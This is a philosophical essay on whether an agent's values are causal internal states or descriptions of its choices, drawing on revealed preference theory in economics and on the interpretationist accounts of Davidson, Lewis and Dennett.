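# Are an Agent's Values Real Internal States or Summaries of Its Behaviour?

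## What it means for a value to be a real internal state

People explain one another's behaviour by what they value. If a neighbour keeps taking jobs with shorter hours and lower pay, her friends might say she values her free time. Economists, neuroscientists and AI researchers explain choices in much the same way, but more mathematically. They and philosophers disagree about what such explanations refer to. On one view, a value is a state inside the agent that causes its choices. On another, it is a compact description of those choices, and looking for it inside the agent is a mistake, like searching a town for its average family. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, ask whether preferences and utilities merely re-describe patterns of behaviour or stand for psychological phenomena as real as electrons.

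A *value* is something we take an agent to care about, and that would explain many of its choices. A *preference* is a ranking of one option over another that we attribute to an agent. A *utility function* assigns a number to each option, with preferred options getting higher numbers. A *desire*, in philosophy, is a state of wanting something, which together with belief explains action. For example, Janet goes to the fridge because she wants a mango and believes there is one in there.

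According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most common theory of desire equates wanting with a *disposition*, a tendency to act in a certain way when the occasion arises. On this theory, Janet can want a mango while she is asleep, because on waking she would do whatever she thought likely to get her one. A disposition is a fact about what an agent would do, whatever makes the agent that way. A *representation* is more specifically an internal state that stands for something, as a mark on a map does. The *functional role* of a state in a larger system consists of what produces it, how it combines with other states, and what it causes. Pettit's *Desire* (1998) discusses an account that identifies desire by its functional role, which is to combine with belief to produce action, and that requires no particular feeling.

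### Two devices that choose alike

Suppose two devices choose between options from a set of ten. On each trial, an operator presents two options and the device picks one. The devices make the same choice for all 45 possible pairs, and their choices fit a single ranking from best to worst.

The first device stores ten numbers, one for each option, and when offered a pair, it picks the option with the higher number. The second device looks up its choice in a table with 45 entries, one for each pair, and stores no numbers for the individual options.

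The devices make the same choices, so an engineer has to open them to tell them apart. To move the top option to the bottom of the first device's ranking, she changes one number, which reverses nine choices. To make the same change in the second device, she has to rewrite nine entries, one for every pair that includes the option. If she adds an eleventh option, one new number determines the first device's choices in all ten new pairs, while the second device needs a separate entry for each pair. With a thousand options, the first device needs a thousand numbers and the second needs 499,500 entries.

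The devices also differ in whether their choices can be inconsistent. The first cannot pick A over B, B over C and C over A, because if A's number is larger than B's and B's is larger than C's, A's must be larger than C's. The second can make such choices if the engineer reverses only the entry for the best and worst options. It will then pick the best over the fifth, the fifth over the worst, and the worst over the best. There are about 35 trillion ways to fill in such a table (2 to the power of 45), and only 3,628,800 of them, roughly one in ten million, match a ranking. So the second device's consistency depends on how someone filled in the table, whereas the first is consistent because of how it works.

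The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) draws a similar contrast between maps and sentences. Moving a mountain on a map also changes its distance from the coast and the direction of the hike to the oasis, whereas correcting a sentence about the mountain's distance from the river leaves all the other sentences unchanged until someone works out the consequences.

### Correlation and control

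"The device values the top option" could mean several things, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

Calling a value a real internal state could mean only that a model in terms of values predicts the behaviour. This is true of both devices, since anyone who knows the ranking can predict all 45 choices. Dietrich and List borrow two terms from the decision theorist Peter Wakker to distinguish models that do more than predict. A *paramorphic* model gets the behaviour right but not the process behind it, while a *homeomorphic* model gets both right. "It compares ten numbers" is a homeomorphic model of the first device and a paramorphic model of the second.

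A stronger claim is that something inside the agent correlates with the modelled value. This is also true of both devices. In the second device's table, the best option wins nine entries, the next wins eight, and the worst wins none, so someone reading the table can recover the entire ranking, although the device never counts the wins. Suppose the engineer adds a part that does count them and writes the ten totals to a separate memory that nothing else reads. The device then contains ten numbers that match the ranking perfectly, but she can overwrite them all without changing any of its choices.

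The strongest claim is that changing the internal thing changes many choices in the expected way. This is true of the numbers in the first device. It is not true of the second device's totals, which affect no choices, or of the individual entries in its table, each of which affects only one. Doubling all ten numbers in the first device changes none of its choices, so these choices give a reason to treat the order of the numbers as real, but not their sizes.

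The difference between the idle totals and the working numbers is the difference between correlation and causal control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates it with a barometer. Falling atmospheric pressure lowers the needle and brings storms, so a low reading predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the weather. In symbols, P(storm | low reading) is greater than P(storm), but P(storm | do(low reading)) equals P(storm). The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks a reading that someone has set rather than observed.

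An *intervention* here means changing one internal state while holding the rest fixed, to see whether behaviour changes. On the philosopher Jim Woodward's version, the intervention must completely override whatever normally sets the state. It may affect the outcome only through that state, must not be caused by anything that affects the outcome by another route, and must leave the outcome's other causes alone. Giving patients a pill can affect their recovery by another route, because being treated may help them even if the drug does nothing. A careless experiment on an agent has the same weakness. Damaging the first device's circuits would also change its choices, without showing that the damaged part held a value.

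No amount of passive observation need settle which case one is in. The same encyclopedia entry gives two sets of equations that agree on every correlation among three quantities and still describe different causes. To apply them to choice, let X be how attractive an option's features are, Y an internal quantity that rises with X, and Z the agent's tendency to pick the option. In one system,

Y = aX + U
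Z = bX + cY + V

where U and V cover all other influences. Here the internal quantity contributes to the choice. In the other system the equation for Y is the same, but Z = dX + W, and Y plays no part in the choice at all. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = (b + ac)X + cU + V, so the two systems fit the same data whenever d = b + ac and W = cU + V. With a = 2, b = 1 and c = 3, for example, d is 7. If an intervention raises Y by one unit, Z goes up by 3 in the first system and by nothing in the second. Experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots, have a tool for each side of this divide: probes read a quantity off a network's internal activity, and steering alters the activity to see what follows.

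### Four positions

*Realism about values* is the view that when we attribute a value to an agent, we are naming an internal state that causes its behaviour. A realist expects anything with values to contain something that, if changed, would shift many of its choices together. The first device contains ten such things, but most realists think the second only behaves as if it ranked the options.

Some artificial systems meet the realist's demand almost trivially. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses the characters that Park and colleagues created in 2023 for a simulated town. Each character runs on a language model and a file of sentences describing its goals and what it has seen. One character's initial description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and the character went round the town inviting every resident. That goal is a line of text that feeds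 into the character's plans, and anyone with access to the file can read or delete it. It is much harder to tell whether the language model that processes the file has goals of its own.

*Interpretationism* holds that an agent has a desire if the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns it that desire, whatever its internal structure. Desire is then a state of the whole organism, and no part has to correspond to it. An interpretationist attributes the same preferences to the two devices and makes no prediction about what is inside either. Daniel Dennett, who defends a view of this kind, treats desires as patterns in behaviour that are real enough to support prediction.

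Thought experiments support both views. The encyclopedia entry on belief gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to credit him with beliefs about tax deadlines before anyone knows what is in his head. But in *Fictionalism and the folk*, Toon recounts Ned Block's case of a machine that behaves just as we do because a giant look-up table holds its response to every possible input. Few of us would want to say it thinks. The machine is just a much larger version of the second device, so anyone who shares that reaction already thinks that what is inside matters to some degree.

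According to *eliminativism*, desires and values don't exist, and a mature science would stop referring to them. The second device fits this view, because its list of 45 entries explains every choice without using a ranking. The first device is harder to reconcile with it. The eliminativist has to say either that ten numbers in a memory are too unlike wanting to be called desires or values, or that real brains contain nothing so orderly.

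*Fictionalism* treats values as consistent and useful objects of thought that correspond to nothing outside the model they belong to. Toon compares talking about minds to describing Italy as a boot. "Crotone is on the arch of the boot" tells a traveller where the town is, though there is no boot. A fictionalist would describe both devices as ranking their options. Finding ten numbers inside the first would be a discovery about its engineering, but the description never depended on it. Fictionalists and eliminativists can agree about everything inside an agent and still disagree about whether to keep talking about desires. *Mental fictionalism* (2022) recommends the view to people who find the arguments for eliminativism persuasive but cannot accept that everyday talk about minds is simply an error.

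Evidence from inside an agent therefore matters most to realists and eliminativists. Realists expect researchers to find values among the agent's internal states, and eliminativists expect them not to, so the findings could show either to be wrong. Interpretationism and fictionalism depend much less on what researchers find.

### How something abstract can be real

A realist can hold that a value is a real internal state without expecting each value to have its own neuron or memory cell. Temperature is the usual example of a quantity that is both abstract and real. A single molecule has no temperature in the ordinary thermodynamic sense, and a vast number of molecular arrangements give a gas the same temperature. People can still set the temperature, and doing so changes the pressure. According to Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels*, temperature counts as a cause of an effect only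 if, once the temperature is fixed, the particular arrangement of molecules makes no further difference to that effect. If arrangements with the same temperature had different effects, "setting the temperature" would be an ambiguous instruction.

The condition allows for exceptions. In principle, one could make a room average 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) points out that nobody has this in mind when setting a thermostat, and that a heater with a fan makes it very unlikely because the fan mixes the air.

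Woodward's condition lets us say something more precise about the second device than that it contains no numbers. An option's count of wins is a definite abstract property of the table, but setting that count to five is ambiguous. The option could beat any of 126 different sets of five rivals out of nine, and these lead to different choices by the device. In the first device, putting an option's number above exactly five others settles all nine comparisons at once. The ambiguity would disappear if the second device had a mechanism, like the heater's fan, that responded to any change in an option's count by rewriting entries until the table matched a ranking again, with the other nine options still in their old order. It would then be reasonable to call the option's rank a real cause of the device's choices, even though no single component stored it. The realist therefore needs something that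 makes the choices change together, and a stored number is only the simplest way to get it.

Abstract explanations also have practical advantages. Dietrich and List consider a cat that goes into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food, because it wants to eat and believes there is food there. If the cat then smells food in the living room, anyone can predict where it will go next, whereas nobody could revise a neuron-by-neuron account to cover the change. An interpretationist can accept this, because it shows that the abstract description is a good one, but a further test, intervention, is needed to show that the description picks out a cause.

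### Moral realism and consciousness

Realism about an agent's values is the view that those values are real internal states. It doesn't require moral realism, the view that some things are good or right as a matter of objective fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) begins by distinguishing an agent's preferences from the impersonal claim that X is better than Y, which isn't about any agent's preferences. The highest number in the first device is a fact about that device, even if the option with that number is worthless or wicked. Someone can hold that a miser's love of money is a real state of his brain while denying that anything, including money, is objectively good.

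Consciousness is harder to set aside completely, although most theories of desire do not require it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's summary of the standard view, on which "a desire is a desire whether it is part of consciousness or not". For example, an unnoticed wish for a new inkstand might make someone clumsy around the old one. But pleasure-based theories hold that wanting something means tending to enjoy it when it seems to be so, and Galen Strawson has argued that desire requires consciousness. If desire requires consciousness, neither device wants anything, and nor does any other machine that cannot feel. The question about causes can still be answered, because an engineer can find out whether a stored number controls a device's choices without knowing whether the device feels anything.

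## Economists define preference by choice, from 1938

Early economists thought of utility as an amount of pleasure, which nobody knew how to measure. By the 1930s Vilfredo Pareto and John Hicks had replaced this amount with a ranking, which shows which options a consumer prefers but not by how much. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to remove the ranking too, with the aim of "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in Guala 2019, *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*). He wanted to derive the theory of demand, which describes how purchases respond to prices and income, from a rule about purchases alone.

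### How purchases reveal a preference

Suppose a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another. Economists call the first basket *revealed preferred* to the second. Samuelson's consistency condition, the *weak axiom*, is that she never buys the second basket when she could afford the first.

The table shows two shoppers who each spend £10 a week on apples and bread. For each week, the last column gives the cost, at that week's prices, of the basket the same shopper bought in the other week.

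| Shopper | Week | Apple | Loaf | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | £1 | £2 | 8 apples, 1 loaf | £10 | £8 |
| Ana | 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | £10 | £17 |
| Ben | 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | £10 | £8 |
| Ben | 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | £10 | £8 |

Ana passes. In week 1 she could have bought her week 2 basket for £8 and turned it down, but in week 2 her week 1 basket would have cost £17, so she could not contradict herself. Ben fails because each week he turned down the other week's basket even though it would have cost £2 less.

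Checking purchases in pairs can miss an inconsistency. For example, a shopper might have £3 a day to spend on one item. On Monday an apple costs £3, a banana £2 and a bag of cherries £4, and she buys the apple. On Tuesday the prices are £4, £3 and £2, and she buys the banana. On Wednesday they are £2, £4 and £3, and she buys the cherries. No two days conflict, but she has chosen the apple over the banana, the banana over the cherries, and the cherries over the apple. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened Samuelson's condition to exclude such cycles. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, explains that the stronger condition has the same implications for demand as the theory of ranked preferences that Samuelson had hoped to replace.

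Sydney Afriat's theorem of 1967 applies to any finite record of prices and purchases. If the record contains no cycle in which at least one rejected basket was strictly cheaper than the basket bought, then there is a utility function that every purchase maximises and that is continuous, always rises with quantity, and is concave, which means roughly that extra units never add more than earlier ones did. If the record does contain such a cycle, no utility function that always rises with quantity can fit it.

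Afriat also showed how to build the function. Give each week's basket a utility, U₁ or U₂, and each week a positive weight, λ₁ or λ₂, which converts pounds into utility. The other week's basket may exceed this week's by at most the weight times its extra cost. For Ana this means

U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁
U₁ ≤ U₂ + 7λ₂

and U₁ = 3, U₂ = 0, with both weights set to 1, will do. For Ben the second line becomes U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂, so each of his baskets would have to be worth less than the other, which is impossible.

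Ana's numbers then give a utility for any basket of *a* apples and *b* loaves, which is the smaller of a + 2b − 7 and 2a + b − 10. Her week 1 basket scores 3, and no basket she could afford that week scores more. But other functions fit her purchases equally well. With U₁ = 6, the formula becomes the smaller of a + 2b − 4 and 2a + b − 10. The first function ranks four apples and three loaves above seven apples and no bread, while the second ranks them the other way round.

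### What a representation theorem proves

Afriat's result is a *representation theorem*. Such theorems prove that an agent whose choices meet certain conditions chooses as if it were maximising a utility function. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, covers choices between gambles. If someone is indifferent between tea for certain and a coin toss for coffee or nothing, the utility of tea must be halfway between those of coffee and nothing. Nothing, tea and coffee could have utilities of 0, 5 and 10, or of 20, 30 and 40. The choices determine the utilities except for the zero point and the unit, so they don't settle whether coffee is "twice as good" as tea.

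None of this shows that anything inside the agent computes a utility. Suppose Ana puts 80% of her money in an envelope marked "apples" and 20% in one marked "bread", and spends whatever is in each. This produces exactly her purchases in the table. Whatever the prices, it also gives her the affordable basket with the highest value of a⁴b, where a is the number of apples and b the number of loaves, so she maximises a utility function she has never considered. (In week 1 its value is 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 × 1, or 4,096.) A second shopper, Cara, compares baskets and buys the one that scores highest on this formula. No record of prices and purchases, however long, could show which woman uses the envelopes and which uses the formula.

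The same goes for the device with the look-up table, and for the utilities that researchers have recently fitted to language models' choices. A good fit does not establish what mechanism produces those choices.

### Gul and Pesendorfer's case for ignoring the mind

Many economists don't regard this as a problem, because they never meant to describe a mechanism. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defended this position uncompromisingly in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, after some economists had begun using brain scanners to study how people choose.

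They reason that two economic models predict either different choices or the same ones. If the predictions differ, economists can use choices to decide between the models, and if they don't, economists have no reason to care which is right. Brain scans therefore add nothing in either case. Dietrich and List separate three claims in the essay: that only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, that a theory's content consists entirely of its implications for choice, and that economists should represent choices as the maximisation of something. Only the second rules out realism, since it makes "Ana uses envelopes" and "Ana compares baskets" the same economic theory in different words.

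Gul and Pesendorfer were making a claim about the subject matter of economic theory, not denying that people have minds. The blog Noahpinion, in *"The Case for Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), stresses that they accepted that psychology could be useful to economists. A commentary on Econlib (2006) agreed that findings in one field cannot refute claims about something else, just as a discovery about cats could not disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But it complained that Gul and Pesendorfer treated economics almost as if it were unrelated to psychology by definition.

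I think the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because whether two models predict the same choices depends on which choices we consider. If Ana and Cara each receive £10 in cash and a £1 voucher that buys only bread, Ana puts the voucher in her bread envelope and buys £3 worth of bread, while Cara treats it as part of an £11 budget and buys £2.20 worth. Gul and Pesendorfer can correctly reply that this difference is choice data. But an economist who had seen the envelopes could have predicted it before anyone issued a voucher, and one who had only the purchase records could not.

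Other critics doubt that economists follow the rule. Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, argues that standard economics already has content that no general procedure for observing choices could reveal. Harrison and Ross, in *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics*, object that the rule is arbitrary because it dismisses some facts about how people process information and keeps others.

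### Choice reveals preference only given beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that a choice reveals nothing about what someone prefers until we know what they believe. Guala gives the example of two men who go to the same restaurant. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but thinks Vesuvio is closed tonight, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers Bella Napoli and thinks both are open, so he goes there too. If preference were just choice, the two men would have the same preference.

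We can't infer Tony's beliefs from his behaviour without already knowing his preferences. If he avoids Vesuvio, he may think it is closed or he may dislike it. Inferring his preferences likewise requires knowing his beliefs, so defining preference by choice still relies on the psychological concepts it was meant to avoid.

Beliefs also come in degrees. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers someone offered an apple or a banana who suspects that the apple is made of wax. Suppose a real apple is worth 10 to her, a banana 6 and a wax apple 0. If she thinks there is a probability p that the apple is wax, taking it is worth 10(1 − p), so she takes the banana once p rises above 0.4. Someone else may take the banana because he prefers bananas even to real apples, so the two can make the same choice with different preferences.

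Hausman's objection has less force against Samuelson's original theory, which assumed that shoppers know exactly what they are buying. It matters much more for gambles and for games, where people's choices depend on what they expect others to do. Economists' models in those areas usually have separate terms for belief and preference. Since a choice in these models depends on both terms, it is hard to see how the preference term could merely summarise choices.

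Hausman instead treats a preference as a *total comparative evaluation*, the agent's ranking of one option above another after considering everything she thinks relevant. Tony ranks Vesuvio first no matter where he eats tonight. Such a ranking is a mental state, and defining preference this way gives the right answer about the two men. The definition also fits Cara well, but Ana may have no such evaluation, since she never compares baskets.

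### Preferences as unobserved causes

Dietrich and List accept that economists may have little evidence besides choices, but argue that preferences can still be real. They point out that archaeologists study broken pots to learn how people lived, and physicists infer electrons from droplets of water in a cloud chamber. In both cases the theory is about more than the evidence for it. On this reading the word "revealed" is apt, because choices are evidence of preferences that exist separately from them.

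Their argument for realism has three premises. The best economic theories of decision-making contain something that plays the role of preferences and beliefs. Researchers in any normal science provisionally accept the things their best theories require, unless they have separate reasons to doubt the theories. Economics is a normal science. So economists should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs are real. Anyone who denies this conclusion has to reject the theories or explain why economics should be an exception.

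In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. Offered only the medium and the small, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples can produce both choices, because he chooses the medium over the small the first time and the small over the medium the second. He might be following a rule of politeness, or he might want his hosts to think well of him. Two guests with these different motives would make the same choices all evening. Dietrich and List argue that there is still a fact about which explanation is right for each guest, and that other evidence can uncover it, such as what he says or how he chooses in new situations. For example, a guest who cares only about his hosts' opinion might well take the large apple if he were alone.

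The argument works well for Tony and Vincent. The theory that explains both men assigns them different preferences and different beliefs, and it correctly predicts that Tony will change his plans if he hears that Vesuvio is open. The argument is less convincing for Ana. A utility function predicts her cash purchases perfectly, and an economist with no other data might reasonably call it the best theory and conclude, wrongly, that she weighs up baskets. Dietrich and List allow for this by making their conclusion provisional and asking economists to look for evidence that separates rival explanations. But then most of the support for realism about a particular preference has to come from that further evidence, and the theory's success is only a reason to look for it.

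Although Dietrich and List think economics needs the mind, they deny that it should be reduced to the study of the brain. They accept that the physical facts about a person fix all the facts about her mind, but they don't think the best explanation of her behaviour must therefore be physical, and they use the example of the hungry cat to show why. Two people who want coffee may have very different neural states, so a law about wanting coffee could become an unmanageable list of such states if it were restated in neural terms. Dietrich and List think Gul and Pesendorfer had a decent case for a "brainless economics" but mistook it for a case for a mindless one. Neural data, including the recordings of value signals discussed later, can still help to choose between psychological explanations.

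### Guala's middle position

Guala agrees that preferences aren't behaviour but doesn't think they are mental states either. He thinks a preference is a disposition that depends on belief, and that different mechanisms can produce it in different agents. The concept of force in physics is similarly abstract, since gravity and electromagnetism both produce forces but need different theories to explain them.

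Economists apply the theory of choice to committees and companies as well as individuals, and a committee's preferences need not come from the same kind of internal process as a person's. Suppose three members rank options A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. By two votes to one, they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. A single person might make the same circular choices because she attends to a different feature in each comparison. The committee and the person have the same disposition to choose, but a psychologist could explain only the person's.

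Dietrich and List would call many such dispositions mental states, because they hold a version of *functionalism* that treats playing the right causal role as at least a sign that something is a mental state. Guala thinks this makes the dispute look more trivial than it is. When behavioural economists ask for more psychology, they want to know what produces people's preferences, while functionalists hoped to understand the mind without studying the mechanisms that produce it. For Guala, psychologists explain why people have the preferences they do, and economists use those preferences to explain behaviour.

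This account fits both pairs of agents. Tony and Vincent have different preferences because they would choose differently if they had the same beliefs. As far as cash purchases go, Ana and Cara share a preference, though it has a different basis in each. But when we find out someone's preference, we learn only that something inside them produces it. A realist in this report's sense wants to know what that something is, a question Guala leaves to other sciences.

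### Recent defences of revealed preference

Several philosophers have since argued that economists can keep the behavioural definition if they give up some of its original aims. Clarke (2016, 2020, discussed by Beck) treats "preference" in economics as a technical term. On this account, saying that someone prefers X to Y means that she would choose X when Y is available in certain circumstances, which can include her beliefs. Tony's choice then shows what he does when he thinks Vesuvio is closed, and he may choose differently when he thinks it is open.

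Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, makes a similar concession by putting beliefs into the description of the options. Under this description, Tony chose an open restaurant over a closed one, while Vincent chose between two open ones, so they never made the same choice. In Beck's account of the proposal, descriptions must be consistent with the agent's beliefs and include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change her choice. Economists would need to know something about beliefs but nothing about motives.

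Guala responds that moves of this kind bring back the psychology that behaviourists wanted to remove. This is a fair objection to Samuelson's programme as many people have understood it, but a weaker one to Thoma, who isn't a behaviourist about minds in general. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the preferences in economic models are too detailed to be everyday mental states. If someone drinks coffee on most days but tea before an important meeting, a model of her choices has to rank "coffee on a day without a meeting" above "tea on a day without a meeting", and reverse the order for days with one. She probably never has a thought that specific. She likes the taste of coffee, and before meetings she wants to stay calm. These simpler desires may be real, and the pattern of her choices helps us infer them, but the pattern is not itself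 a mental state. Treating preferences as patterns of choice also lets economists apply one theory to deliberate choices, habits, and the behaviour of rats and pigeons, without claiming that they all work alike.

Beck replies that functionalists get the same generality, since they too allow different mechanisms to play the same role. Beck also suspects that Thoma's descriptions reintroduce motives. Economists would have to include the meeting and leave out the colour of the cup, and the obvious reason is that the woman cares about the meeting and not the colour. I find this second point less decisive, because an observer could discover by varying both that meetings change her choices and cup colours don't, without knowing why.

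Explaining choices is a bigger difficulty for the behavioural view. If preferring the vegetarian dish is the same thing as choosing it, the preference cannot cause the choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that explanations needn't cite causes, because a theory can also explain by bringing many separate facts under a few patterns. Ana's utility function does this for her choices, but it does so equally well for Cara's, so this kind of explanation cannot show why one of them would buy more bread with a voucher.

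Beck tests the causal question with an intervention. According to a standard axiom of decision theory, someone who prefers coffee to tea should also prefer a coin toss for coffee to a coin toss for tea. Suppose a bystander knocks her hand so that she picks up the tea. The accident changes which drink she takes but gives her no reason to change which coin toss she chooses. So the first choice doesn't cause the second, and whatever makes them agree must be a cause of both. A defender of revealed preference can accept this and say that preferences describe the agreement without causing it, but this account doesn't explain what does cause it.

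The same test works on Ana. If a shopkeeper slips an extra loaf into her basket this week, she shops the same way next week. If someone persuades her to put 70% of her money in the apple envelope and 30% in the bread envelope, her purchases change at every price, just as they would if she had come to like bread more. The split between the envelopes is a real cause of her choices, and a realist who looked for one would find it. But the realist wouldn't find any record of how good one basket is compared with another, which Cara has and Ana has never needed.

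## Philosophers define desire by interpretation, 1970s to 1991

Tony's trip to Bella Napoli did not show which pizza he preferred, because it also depended on his belief that Vesuvio was closed. By the 1970s several philosophers had accepted that an observer can infer what people want from their behaviour only by also considering what they believe. They concluded that an interpreter has to work out a person's beliefs and desires together, from a large body of behaviour, and this became the basis of interpretationism.

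### Davidson's radical interpretation

The idea grew out of a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine imagined a translator who has to make sense of a completely unknown language by watching its speakers and their surroundings. He concluded that no translation would be uniquely correct. His student Donald Davidson adapted the thought experiment to cover what people believe and want, and called it *radical interpretation*.

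Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, a collection of earlier essays, gives the example of a climber who wants to see into the next valley. She can climb K1, which is easier but may not give her the view, or K2, which is harder but certain to give it. She ranks K1 with the view best, K1 without it worst, and K2 in between. Suppose these outcomes are worth 10, 0 and 5 to her. If she thinks the chance of a view from K1 is p, climbing it is worth 10p, so she will choose K1 when p is above 0.5.

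An observer who knew these values and saw her set off up K1 could infer that she thought a view was more likely than not, but no one could infer her values or her belief from the choice alone.

In the 1920s Frank Ramsey showed that an observer who sees enough of a person's choices can work out her beliefs and desires separately. Suppose she prefers wine to water, but doesn't care whether she gets "wine if the coin lands heads, water if tails" or the reverse. She must think heads and tails equally likely, or she would want the wine on the likelier side. The observer can then use her choices among gambles on the coin to build a scale of utilities, much as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and use that scale to measure her other beliefs. If she is indifferent between a prize worth 7 and a gamble worth 10 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, she thinks the chance of rain is 0.7.

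But Ramsey's observer has to describe the gambles to her, which assumes that she understands the words as he does. Davidson had argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that a radical interpreter cannot start with detailed knowledge of a speaker's beliefs and intentions. The interpreter therefore has to work out what she believes, what she wants and what she means. Davidson starts from simpler evidence, her preference for one sentence being true rather than another. An interpreter can discover this preference without understanding either sentence.

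The interpreter first finds the logical words. Davidson borrows a version of decision theory from Richard Jeffrey in which a sentence's *desirability* is roughly how much someone would welcome learning that it is true. Learning that it will either snow tomorrow or not is worth nothing, so that sentence scores zero. A sentence and its negation can't both score above zero, because they can't both be good news. Davidson shows that if an expression joins pairs of sentences, and the speaker's preferences always fit this rule, the expression can only mean "not both". The interpreter can then use it to define "not", "and" and "or".

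Once the interpreter can recognise a negation, her preferences also reveal how strongly she believes each sentence. If p is the probability she gives a sentence, d its desirability and d′ the desirability of its negation, the good and bad news must balance:

pd + (1 − p)d′ = 0, so p = 1 / (1 − d/d′)

Davidson compares a sentence that rules out nuclear war tomorrow with one about finding a quarter in the street. Someone might find the two equally desirable, say with a desirability of 1 each. War would be a catastrophe, so the negation of the first sentence might have a desirability of −9,999. Not finding a quarter would hardly matter, so the negation of the second might have a desirability of −0.001. The formula then gives a probability of 0.9999 for no war and about 0.001 for finding the quarter.

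Next the interpreter looks for whatever in the world changes these probabilities. If one sentence becomes almost certain for her whenever she stands in a downpour, and less certain when she can't see well, the sentence probably means that it is raining. If a second sentence raises the probability of the first, it might be about a patter on the roof. Once enough sentences have meanings, her beliefs and desires have contents too. If she wants a sentence to be true, and it means that poverty is eradicated, then she wants poverty to be eradicated.

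This works only if the interpreter makes assumptions about her. If she walks into the rain without an umbrella, she may want to get wet, or she may want to stay dry and think the sun is shining. An interpreter who could attribute any belief to her could make any behaviour fit any desire. Davidson's *principle of charity* therefore requires the interpreter to treat her as largely consistent, right about most plain matters, and similar to himself in her main values. Davidson thinks the interpreter has no choice about this, because a creature nobody could understand in terms of our own beliefs and values is "a creature without what we mean by 'thoughts'".

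The argument is more convincing for beliefs than for values. If a speaker didn't usually believe it was raining when it was, nothing would connect her sentence to rain. Davidson says that the interpreter must likewise identify what she wants by finding objects that affect them both. That suggests they must care about many of the same things, but not that they must agree about which are good. An interpreter could learn her word for rain from her beliefs and then discover that she hopes for rain on every holiday.

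### Lewis's six constraints

In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) gives the interpreter much more information. In his thought experiment, the interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, and everything his particles have ever done, but nothing about his mind. The interpreter has to work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his sentences mean. Lewis wants to know how the physical facts about Karl settle the facts about his mind, not how anyone could discover those facts in practice. He proposes six constraints that the solution should satisfy as well as possible.

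| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires roughly what we would have in his place |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for his bodily movements |
| Truthfulness | He tries to use his sentences only when they are true, and expects others to do the same |
| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of all his sentences |
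| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally expresses what he believes |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or ours |

Lewis's principle of charity allows for more differences in values than Davidson's. Karl's desires needn't match ours, but the same basic values should produce our desires given our beliefs, and Karl's desires given his. This holds only approximately, because training can change someone's basic values. Karl may have learned to like raw eel, for example.

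The two philosophers also differ over what to work out first. Davidson solves for meaning, belief and desire together. Lewis prefers to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from his life history and all his behaviour, treating speech as just one kind of behaviour, before asking what Karl's sentences mean. The order matters for animals, because Lewis's first step could work for a dog, whereas Davidson thinks only creatures that communicate with others can have thoughts.

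Lewis accepts that some cases have no single right answer. Every interpretation of a compulsive thief's desires may fit the constraints badly, and several may fit equally well. But he refuses to believe that two different interpretations could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he says, it would show that we had not yet found all the constraints. He calls this belief a credo and offers no argument for it. Researchers in machine learning later proved that the same behaviour can fit many different goals.

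Lewis's data include everything inside Karl, but none of the six constraints requires his brain to work in a particular way. They would assign Karl the same preferences whether he shopped with envelopes, as Ana does, or compared baskets. Lewis (1983) revised the problem in another respect in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, where he calls his original statement too individualistic because it would be the right question only if Karl were a unique being.

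### Dennett's three stances

Daniel Dennett's version is less concerned with language. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considers how to predict the moves of a chess computer. From the *physical stance*, one would trace the electrical energy through its circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the *design stance*, one assumes that the machine will work as designed and works through the steps of its program. If the program is too complicated for that, one can still take the *intentional stance* and ask what move would be best for a player who wanted to win and knew the position.

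Each shortcut adds an assumption that can fail. Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips, but they would need physics to predict what it will do when pumped full of liquid helium. Someone taking the intentional stance assumes both that the system works and that it acts rationally, so their predictions can also fail when a chess program has a blind spot.

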